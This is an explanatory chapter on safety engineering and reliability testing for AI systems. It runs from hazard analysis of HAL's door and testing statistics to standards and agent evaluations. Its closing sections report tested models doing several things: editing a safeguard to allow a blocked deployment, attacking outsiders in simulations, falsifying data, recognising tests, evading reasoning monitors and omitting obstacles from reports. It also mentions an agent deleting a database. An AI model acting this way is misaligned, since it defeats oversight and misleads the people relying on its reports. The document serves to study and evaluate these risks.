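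The analyst begins with the losses to avoid, here the death of a crew member or the loss of the ship. Two hazards could lead to these losses. Someone may be stuck outside while their air runs out (H1), or an occupied part of the ship may lose its air (H2).

Engineers next draw a diagram of who controls what. The astronaut gives orders to HAL, and HAL sends "open" or "close" commands to the door's motor. Sensors report the door's position, the pressure in the pod bay and whether the inner door has sealed. HAL uses these reports to form a picture of the bay, which engineers call its process model. Thomas (2013) stresses in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* that accidents often happen because a controller's process model is wrong.

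The third step looks for unsafe commands. A command can be missing when people need it, or present when it is dangerous. It can also come at the wrong time, or last too short or too long a time. For "open", this gives:

| How the command goes wrong | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | An astronaut waits outside in a pod with little air left | H1 |
| Given when unsafe | Somebody is working in the bay without a spacesuit | H2 |
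| Too early | The inner door has not sealed yet | H2 |
| Too late | The door opens after the astronaut's air has run out | H1 |
| Stops too soon | The door halts half open and the pod does not fit through | H1 |
| Lasts too long | The door stays open, so nobody can refill the bay with air | H1 |

The handbook has a fixed form for each entry, and JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a guide from a Japanese trade association for embedded systems, recommends it as a template. An entry names the controller, whether it gives or withholds the command, the command itself, the circumstances and the hazard, but not the controller's motive. The handbook's example is an automatic brake that gives the brake command during a normal take-off. The door's first entry would read, "HAL does not provide 'open' while an astronaut is outside with little air left (H1)."

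Motives appear only in the last step, when the analyst asks how each unsafe command could come about. HAL might withhold "open" for several reasons:

- HAL refuses because it puts the mission first.
- A faulty sensor leads HAL to believe that someone in the bay has no spacesuit.
- The pod's radio has failed, so HAL never receives the order.
- HAL is waiting for a confirmation, and the astronaut does not know that he has to give one.

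If HAL obeyed but the door's motor had jammed, the astronaut would still be stuck outside. Engineers therefore treat refusal as an ordinary hazard, one of several possible causes of the door staying shut.

Something similar killed two people in 1993 in an aircraft with no AI on board. A Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw that September in a crosswind on a wet runway. According to Thomas (2018), its software allowed reverse thrust only with at least 6.3 tons of weight on each main leg of the landing gear. The rule made sense, because reverse thrust in flight can cause a crash. But the aircraft touched down on one side first, and its wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up. The software delayed the wheel brakes by four seconds and reverse thrust by nine, by which time the aircraft had used more than half of the runway. The software had worked as its designers intended, and Airbus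 afterwards lowered the threshold to 2 tons.

### An override that does not depend on the motive

A hand crank on the outside of the ship that moves the door without the motor would deal with every cause on the list, whether HAL was hostile, was mistaken or had not heard the order. For this to work, the crank must not share HAL's power supply, wiring or software, and HAL must have no way to lock it.

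The crank could create the opposite hazard, because a frightened astronaut might open the outer door before the inner one is sealed. A mechanical bar that blocks the outer door until the inner one seals would prevent that. It would also stop HAL from venting the ship through this door, as HAL does through the airlocks in Clarke's novel. Discovery's emergency airlock is close to an override like the crank, but Bowman has to use it without a helmet. An analyst who listed "the astronaut is wearing a helmet" as an assumption might have asked what happens if he isn't.

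HAL's motive still matters in one respect, because a hostile computer, unlike a jammed motor, might use a pod's arms to break the crank. Engineers therefore have to check what else the computer controls. The crank also doesn't help crew members in hibernation. Their life support needs its own analysis, and perhaps equipment that keeps running unless a person switches it off.

### How often a failure may happen

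No design brings the chance of failure to zero, so somebody has to set a limit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the right measure depends on the system's job. Engineers limit failures per hour for a machine in constant control of something dangerous. They limit the probability of failure when called on for an emergency system, which acts only when something else has gone wrong. The door needs an hourly limit on opening without reason and a limit on the probability that it stays shut when told to open.

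The best-known target comes from civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure must happen less than once in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this is less extreme than it sounds. Over 30 years in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that only just met the target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

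Other uses justify weaker limits. Even a moderately reliable surgical robot may reduce the risk to patients if human surgeons make more mistakes than it does. Military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because a simple, conservative design may protect its users less well against an enemy. Emil Michael's argument about the hypersonic missile involves this kind of trade-off.

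### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of failing in each trial. If the trials are independent, the probability that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Engineers commonly ask for 95% confidence, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When failures are rare, a system that fails three times on average in *n* trials has about a 5% chance of not failing at all, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 1,000 obedient runs in DeepMind's shutdown test were therefore still compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%.

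The rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. Running one prompt a thousand times shows how a model responds to that prompt, but gives little evidence of how it will respond in other situations. The assumption also fails if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and adding more runs does not fix this.

Kalra and Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars have a death rate no higher than that, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

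That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to measure a death rate of this size to within 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, and that about 96 people would die in those miles.

Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one are enough to show that a car does no worse than human drivers. Waymo can therefore make a strong case about injuries but a weaker one about rarer events. It counts 10 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 262 expected for human drivers. It also counts six head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, compared with an expected seven, but these are too few to show a difference between its cars and human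 drivers.

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but they don't settle how its death rate compares with that of human drivers. The calculation requires that no deaths occur over that distance, and that the roads resemble those used to calculate the human average, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets. Waymo also changed its software repeatedly during those miles.

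### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

By the 3/*n* rule, engineers need about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours. Running one copy continuously for that long would take about 342,000 years, and running a thousand copies at once would still take about 342 years.

One way to estimate a program's failure rate is to test it, repair each fault and extrapolate from the improvement. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, cites an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs. But the remaining faults would cause failures less and less often, and finding the last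 of the 23 would alone take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Repairs can also add faults. They see no way to be confident in a repair except by running the software for a long time afterwards, and there is no upper limit to the damage a bad repair could do.

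Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million runs and run once a second. If they fail independently, the system will fail only about once in 100 million hours, because two versions will rarely fail together. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the system's chance of failure could be as high as about 1% per hour. In an experiment by John Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would allow, partly because some inputs are hard for every programmer. Copies of one AI model have even more in common, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

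Engineers also have other evidence, such as a company's record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming no prior opinion about the chance of success. Ten successes leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure, which is far too high for an airliner. By a similar calculation, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and only a 1 in 10 chance of running for another 9,000. An engineer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test must already more or less believe, before the test, that the system will run that long.

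Engineers can still measure software reliability in at least one realistic case, as Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*. He warns that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. His disagreement with Butler and Finelli is smaller than the papers' titles suggest, because a modest reliability target needs far less testing than a strict one. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can show a system meets even a very strict target if it rarely receives new inputs and testers can run through them quickly.

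In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that they ever set a fixed limit on what testing can prove. Faster computers now allow very long simulated tests, but engineers then have to trust both the simulator and the program that judges whether each response was correct. Driverless car companies face this problem when they add simulated miles to real ones.

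A strict target is easier to demonstrate if the pod bay door has a second, independent way to open. Suppose the crew can tolerate being locked out once in a million attempts. Showing that HAL alone meets this target would take 3 million trials without a failure. But if HAL and the crank each fail at most once in a thousand attempts, and their failures are independent, both will fail at most once in a million. About 3,000 trials of each without a failure would support the once-in-a-thousand rate.

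This calculation is valid only if the motor and the crank fail independently. If ice on the hinges stops both once in 10,000 attempts, the crew will be locked out about a hundred times as often as calculated, and 3,000 trials would have a 74% chance of missing the problem. Engineers call this a common mode failure. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023) explain why software is particularly prone to it in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for pieces of equipment with separate housings and power supplies, but not for separately written programs. A mechanical crank is therefore much easier to justify as a backup for HAL than a second system like HAL.

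### From evidence to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim that somebody could dispute, such as "an astronaut outside can get in within five minutes, whatever HAL, the ship's computer, does". To support this claim, engineers would use drawings to show that the airlock's hand crank shares no power or wiring with HAL, test records to show how often the crank sticks, and a trial to show that a person in a spacesuit can turn it in time. The case also states its assumptions, such as that the astronaut is wearing a helmet.

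A safety case has to cover each serious hazard separately. One based on Waymo's low overall crash rate, for example, would miss its cars' tendency to enter closed lanes.

Reviewers then look for gaps. Littlewood and Strigini want them to state how confident they are in each claim, because some of the doubt concerns the argument itself. For example, the test records may be accurate but come from a warm hangar where no ice could form. When the evidence falls short, Littlewood and Strigini say people can accept a greater risk, at least at first, but should do so openly rather than stretch the technical evidence to fit the target.

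Monitoring then tests the case against real use. Failure counts mean little unless the operator also records how much the system has been used. Pan and colleagues examined 479 events in which four companies' test cars dropped out of self-driving mode in California between late 2017 and late 2019. The companies rank differently by number of events than by events per mile. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but the events varied so much that this could have been chance. Cruise and Pony AI did improve. An operator could easily mistake random variation over a few months for a real change.

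### What changes when the software has learned

In conventional engineering, designers specify what the whole system must do, divide this into requirements for each part, and test each part against its requirements. This is hard to do for a system that learned from examples, because nobody can write a complete specification of something such as what a pedestrian looks like. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges the problem in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. It says that regulators have to examine the data and the process that produced a learned model as well as the model's behaviour, because they cannot separate the behaviour from them.

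Inputs outside the tested range cause a further difficulty. An engineer who has seen a bridge carry 40 tonnes can be confident that it will carry 20. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out long before language models that engineers cannot make the same inference about software, because its failures come more from unexpected combinations of events than from too much of any one thing. Designers therefore cannot build in a safety margin by testing software under a heavier load. For example, a Waymo that follows a police officer's hand signals in a hundred tests may lose track of them when something passes between it and the officer.

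Hazard analysis handles this better than statistics do. An analyst can ask what happens if the car misses a closure without listing every arrangement of cones that could cause the error. But the analyst still has to think of the hazard. A language model that controls many tools can combine commands in an enormous number of ways, so engineers may do better to restrict the tools than to analyse every use of them.

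The software may also change after approval. If a robotaxi fleet covers 20 million miles a month, it needs almost 14 months to drive Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. A company that updates its software every month will never complete the test on a single version. It can reasonably argue that most of the earlier evidence still applies, but it has to show that the update did not make the software less safe in other ways.

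A system's surroundings can also change. Pan and colleagues describe an assistant that finds an outdated maintenance procedure and presents it as current, and a technician follows it. This can happen because the document library changed, even if the model did not. Pan and colleagues advise companies to record every change to the model, its instructions and its tools, and to retest the affected parts. This is expensive, but otherwise companies rely on evidence about an earlier version of the system.

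A human supervisor does not remove these problems. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It also asks whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions, a question that applied to the pilots of the 737 MAX.

### What standards and regulators ask for in 2026

ISO 26262, the older international safety standard for cars, covers malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming fault. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers harm from a system that has no fault but is not good enough for the situation, such as a car that cannot recognise a closure sign, and harm from misuse that its makers could have foreseen. Developers who follow it reduce the dangerous situations they know about and search for ones they don't. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 as a specification rather than a full standard, extends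 this work to parts of a car that use AI, including their training data.

UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole product and lists the subjects the case must address. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements in use that would reveal if the case's assumptions were wrong, but it sets no mileage or failure rate to pass. All four standards are voluntary in themselves. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety rules, and the regulator often steps in only after a problem appears, as it did with Waymo's recalls.

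Aviation regulators approve aircraft before they fly, but they have never had proof that software meets the billion-hour target. Littlewood and Strigini note that the target they quote excluded software faults. Regulators relied instead on rules for how companies develop and check their programs. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing alone cannot show the safety that avionics need. Airliners still have a very good record, which suggests that careful development achieves more safety than anyone can prove beforehand. But that record is for conventional software, and learned systems have no comparable record.

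EASA classifies AI by how much people remain involved. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with people and may act under their supervision, and Level 3 systems run operations with little or no human intervention. HAL would be at Level 3. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), they cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. The comment period closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

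Level 3 has only draft guidance so far, in a concept paper that EASA published for comment in June 2026. The paper also covers systems that learn by trial and error. Companies do not always have to wait for final rules, because EASA already applies its earlier concept papers to individual projects through special conditions. The products closest to use are modest, such as the cockpit assistant Ryan describes, which helps a crew compare options and identify what they are unsure of, while the pilot makes the decision.

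EASA says AI must not lower the level of safety that people expect of aviation. This requirement is easy to apply to an assistant whose advice a pilot can check, and the agency suggests that tools may need no separate approval if someone independently verifies all their output. It will be much harder to apply at Level 3, where there may be no one present to check.

The main standard in industrial control is IEC 61508, which defines four levels of safety integrity. At the strictest level, a function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. For software, the standard recommends stricter working practices at each higher level. Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that its users still could not agree on how reliable those practices make software. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at any level except the lowest. A 2024 ISO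 and IEC technical report discusses how AI could be used in safety functions, for example under the supervision of a conventional system, but it offers guidance rather than requirements.

Factories and power stations can often avoid the question by keeping their emergency equipment separate. A learned system may adjust the temperature of a reactor vessel, while a small device with its own sensor can shut the process down in an emergency. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a nuclear protection system can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. It is still hard to prove that such a device is perfect. The one at Britain's Sizewell B power station had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the design for a later British reactor called for one in a billion. But engineers can read all of the device's code and test it on its own, and it can work without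 interpreting what the learned system is doing.

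## How AI agents are tested before release

Nobody can read a language model line by line, as engineers can read the code in a small emergency shutdown device, so developers find out what an AI agent will do mostly by giving it tasks and watching. They usually report one accuracy score, the share of tasks the agent completed in a single attempt at each. An operator cannot tell from that score whether the agent would complete the same tasks tomorrow, whether it can recognize when it is about to fail, or how much damage its failures do.

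### Four kinds of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set out to measure these things separately. They took four questions from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries:

- Consistency: does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions?
- Robustness: does it still work when somebody rewords the request or a tool breaks?
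- Predictability: does its stated confidence show when it is likely to fail?
- Safety: how often does it break rules, and how serious are the violations?

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, in which an assistant must browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

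Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the team turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's choice of words, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences in the hardware. They then reran the tasks with five paraphrases of each instruction. In other runs, they made tools fail with 20% probability or changed details such as date formats and the names of tool settings. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1.

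After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, read the record of each run and judged whether the agent had broken a rule, for example by opening a customer's account without checking who was asking.

### Outcome consistency

If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The agent's overall score is the average across all tasks.

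Systems A and B, the earlier examples for error-incoherence, both fail in 20% of runs. System A always fails the same tasks, so *p* is 0 or 1 on every task and its outcome consistency is 1.0. System B has a *p* of 0.8 on every task, which gives (1.6 − 1)², or 0.36. A high score means that an operator can find out which tasks the agent fails and keep it away from them. It does not mean that the agent performs well, since an agent that failed every task every time would also score 1.

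Five runs per task are rather few for this measure. System B's long-run score is 0.36, but it would average about 0.49 in tests of five runs, because small samples tend to make an agent look more consistent than it is. The published scores are therefore probably too high for the more erratic agents.

Different ways of scoring repeated runs can also give very different impressions of the same agent. In five attempts, System B would succeed at least once on 99.97% of tasks, but all five times on only 33%. For System A, both figures are 80%. A company could truthfully advertise System B's 99.97%, but the 33% is closer to the measure a hospital needs if it relies on the agent every day.

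### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well its confidence ratings separate successes from failures. Researchers measure discrimination by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

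An agent can be well calibrated without its confidence separating successes from failures, and the reverse is also possible. An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which 20 tasks it will fail. A second agent might also complete 80 tasks, but report 60% confidence on each of those and 50% on each failure. It is badly calibrated, but an operator who noticed the pattern could have a person check every task rated below 55% and catch all the failures.

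Rabanser and colleagues combine both qualities in the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. They subtract this average from 1, so higher is better. The first agent, which gives no warning, scores 0.84, slightly above the 0.82 of the second, whose warnings are perfect. A buyer who plans to have people check doubtful cases should therefore look at discrimination by itself.

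### What changed in two years

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour may be easier in τ-bench's more structured setting, though they don't rule out other causes.

Outcome consistency was low across the models. Agents usually chose the same kinds of action across runs, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways. Agents' use of time and computing power also varied a lot between runs of the same task, especially on GAIA. A delay is a nuisance in a web search, but the hazard analysis of HAL's door counted a late command as a hazard.

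Most models performed well when tools broke or formats changed. Results varied much more between models when requests were reworded, and several became considerably less accurate on the GAIA benchmark. People giving orders in an emergency will not all use the wording that developers tested.

The team reports that calibration improved noticeably in recent models, particularly Claude. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. In the detailed results, however, every agent was still severely overconfident on τ-bench, and only the newer Claude models had improved, and then only modestly. For most agents, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence raised accuracy no more than setting aside tasks at random.

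The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The team calculates a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1, but leaves this score out of the overall average. An agent that did catastrophic harm in 1% of its tasks and none in the rest would score 0.99, a figure readers could easily overlook among the others.

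### How far these results carry over

Neither benchmark tests a safety-critical setting. The τ-bench agent can expose a customer's data or cancel the wrong flight, but it cannot injure anyone. The tests are also small, with five runs of each of 26 tasks, or 130 runs per model. By the 3/*n* rule, 130 runs without a serious violation would still be compatible with a violation rate as high as 2.3%. The true upper limit is higher, because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

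Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each benchmark, and other scaffolds could give different results. They did not test deliberate attacks. They also point out that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing a goal its user does not share.

The team argues that measures like these could have exposed the weakness in Replit's agent before it deleted Jason Lemkin's database, for instance by checking whether the agent still obeyed a ban on deletion after someone reworded the ban. That is plausible, but the team did not test Replit's agent, and the check would have worked only if testers had thought to give the agent a database it could delete.

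Pan and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a right answer counts as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. This makes sense for an agent that advises on drug doses, because a faulty method that gets one patient's dose right may get the next patient's wrong. The stricter standard is harder to apply because testers have to judge the reasoning as well as the result.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews everything it does, but it would be unacceptable working alone.

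### Faults too rare to appear in tests

Suppose a fault has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring each time people use a system. The probability that it never appears in 10,000 tests is 0.99999 to the power of 10,000, or about 90%. If people use the system a million times a day, the fault will occur about ten times a day. Testers would need to run about 300,000 tests without seeing the fault to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000.

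A model does not always give the same answer to the same request, so a request that gets a harmless answer in one test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful one later. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this chance, which they call the request's elicitation probability. Testers can then see how likely each request is to cause a failure, even if none did during testing.

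The team then looked at the riskiest requests in a sample and how the highest probability of causing the behaviour rose with sample size. For example, the riskiest of 100 requests might have a 1 in 100 million chance (10⁻⁸) and the riskiest of 1,000 a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴), which halves the exponent. In the pattern Jones and colleagues use, each tenfold increase in requests shrinks the exponent by the same factor, so the riskiest of 10,000 requests should have about a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 10. They fit this pattern to the ten riskiest requests in the sample.

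Researchers tested a method for forecasting risk on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method, and underestimating is the more dangerous error when people's safety is at stake. But the average error across all sample sizes was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten.

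A second experiment tested behavior closer to HAL's. Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 system prompts that would give a model different jobs and personalities, in fields such as sales and medicine. They then gave the same model these prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. From a sample of the prompts, they forecast the highest probability of a self-preserving, power-seeking or similar answer. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 when no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The researchers warn that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does in more open situations.

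The method relies on people making the same kinds of request after release as the testers made before it. A sample of HAL's ordinary work, for example, would not have included an order to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only for numbers of requests up to about a thousand times the sample size, while popular models answer billions of requests.

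*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the chance that a particular request will produce a harmful answer. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, collect harmful answers from it, and then correct for how much less likely the original model is to give them. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an ordinary test of 500 samples would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful answers.

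This requires access to the model's internals, which most customers don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers models that testers can study only from outside. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model so that its risk on a small set of tasks accurately predicts its risk on a larger set. Such a model would be easier to plan around, but not necessarily safer.

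### Tests that tempt a model

Testers can also make misconduct easier to observe by writing situations that invite it. The blackmail tests did this, but they left the model few alternatives to harming someone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes tests that always include a safe way to finish the task. Astra worked in simulated office software with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and the testers counted outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. In another test, the model came across a simulated message board containing improper instructions, such as to disclose private information.

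OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and let the new model continue, while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user wanted to deploy an emergency change from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra edited the safeguard to allow an exception and tried again.

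The table compares Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It includes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, in which a model helping with research could falsify the data.

| Result | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or unauthorised outcome in office tasks | 3.4% | 18.8% |
| The same, with a written policy on when to ask for approval | 3.0% | 8.0% |
| Followed improper instructions on the message board | 0% | 52% |
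| Falsified data in Apollo's test | 0.17% | 36% |
| Misconduct at level 3 or above in replayed tasks | 0.063% | 0.135% |

Most of these figures are a poor guide to how often misconduct happens in everyday use, because the testers designed the situations to cause trouble. The replayed tasks are a better guide, at least to work inside OpenAI. Astra's 0.063% is 34 cases, or about one in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a million tasks a day would produce about 630 cases. Neither model reached level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan, but finding none in 54,218 tasks is still compatible with a rate of about one in 18,000.

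After the July incident with Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated hacking exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that Astra attacked outsiders more often than Sol and GPT-5.5 did. In this respect, the result contradicts OpenAI's conclusion that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

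According to OpenAI's card, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A clear rule prevented most of the attacks, as it did with most of the models in the shutdown tests, but an operator has to think of it first. Both organisations can be right because they tested different things. A hospital choosing between the two models would learn more from a test that resembled its own work than from either organisation's verdict.

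### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) is named after a comment Claude Sonnet 4.5 made to its testers. Similar comments appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe but said it urgently needed to make its test scenarios more realistic.

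One way to test an AI agent before release is to replay real work in a simulation. OpenAI gave a model pairs of records, one real and one from Astra's simulated work, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models doing real work.

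Suppose Astra behaved perfectly whenever it wrote about being tested, but only because it had recognised the test. If it had instead misbehaved in those tasks as often as in the rest, it would have had about 38 serious cases instead of 34. Test recognition could explain the whole difference from Sol's 73 only if Astra had recognised more than half of the tasks as tests, mostly without writing it down. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than Sol.

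A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test without revealing this in its written reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The 9.6% figure is therefore better read as a minimum. It also applies only to the replayed coding tasks, and a model may find an artificial temptation much easier to spot. The AI news site Transformer quotes Apollo's conclusion that, given this awareness of being tested, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". That conclusion also covers the large fall in Apollo's own result in the table, from 36% to 0.17%.

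OpenAI says testers can treat results from a model that reasons about its graders much like results from a test it saw in training. This is a sensible precaution, given how misleading Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail scores were after the model was trained on similar scenarios. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to the card saying that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

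The trend continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November. Its system card, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. The new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He may be right, but a model that behaved equally well in and out of tests would produce the same scores.

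### What outside evaluators see and publish

Companies choose which of their own results to put in a system card, so outside tests are a useful check. Outside evaluators of OpenAI's recent models had more access than ordinary customers but not much time. Apollo tested a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days, and on two of them it could run large numbers of tests and read the model's reasoning. OpenAI's system card includes Apollo's results.

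AISI tested the same model before release with the model's filters against cyberattacks turned off, to see what it would attempt if nothing blocked it. OpenAI's card summarises the findings, and AISI published its own report on 28 September, more than three weeks after the release. AISI also published its own report on the July test of Anthropic's Mythos 5, which ran without such filters.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the clearest timetable. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, received access on 26 October and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. It could test several versions of the model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. With the outer filters off, one early version rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused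 every request in that test.

SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release, and published its findings on 2 December. OpenAI could act on the findings before the release, but customers who adopted the model on the first day could not read SecureBio's own account until two weeks later.
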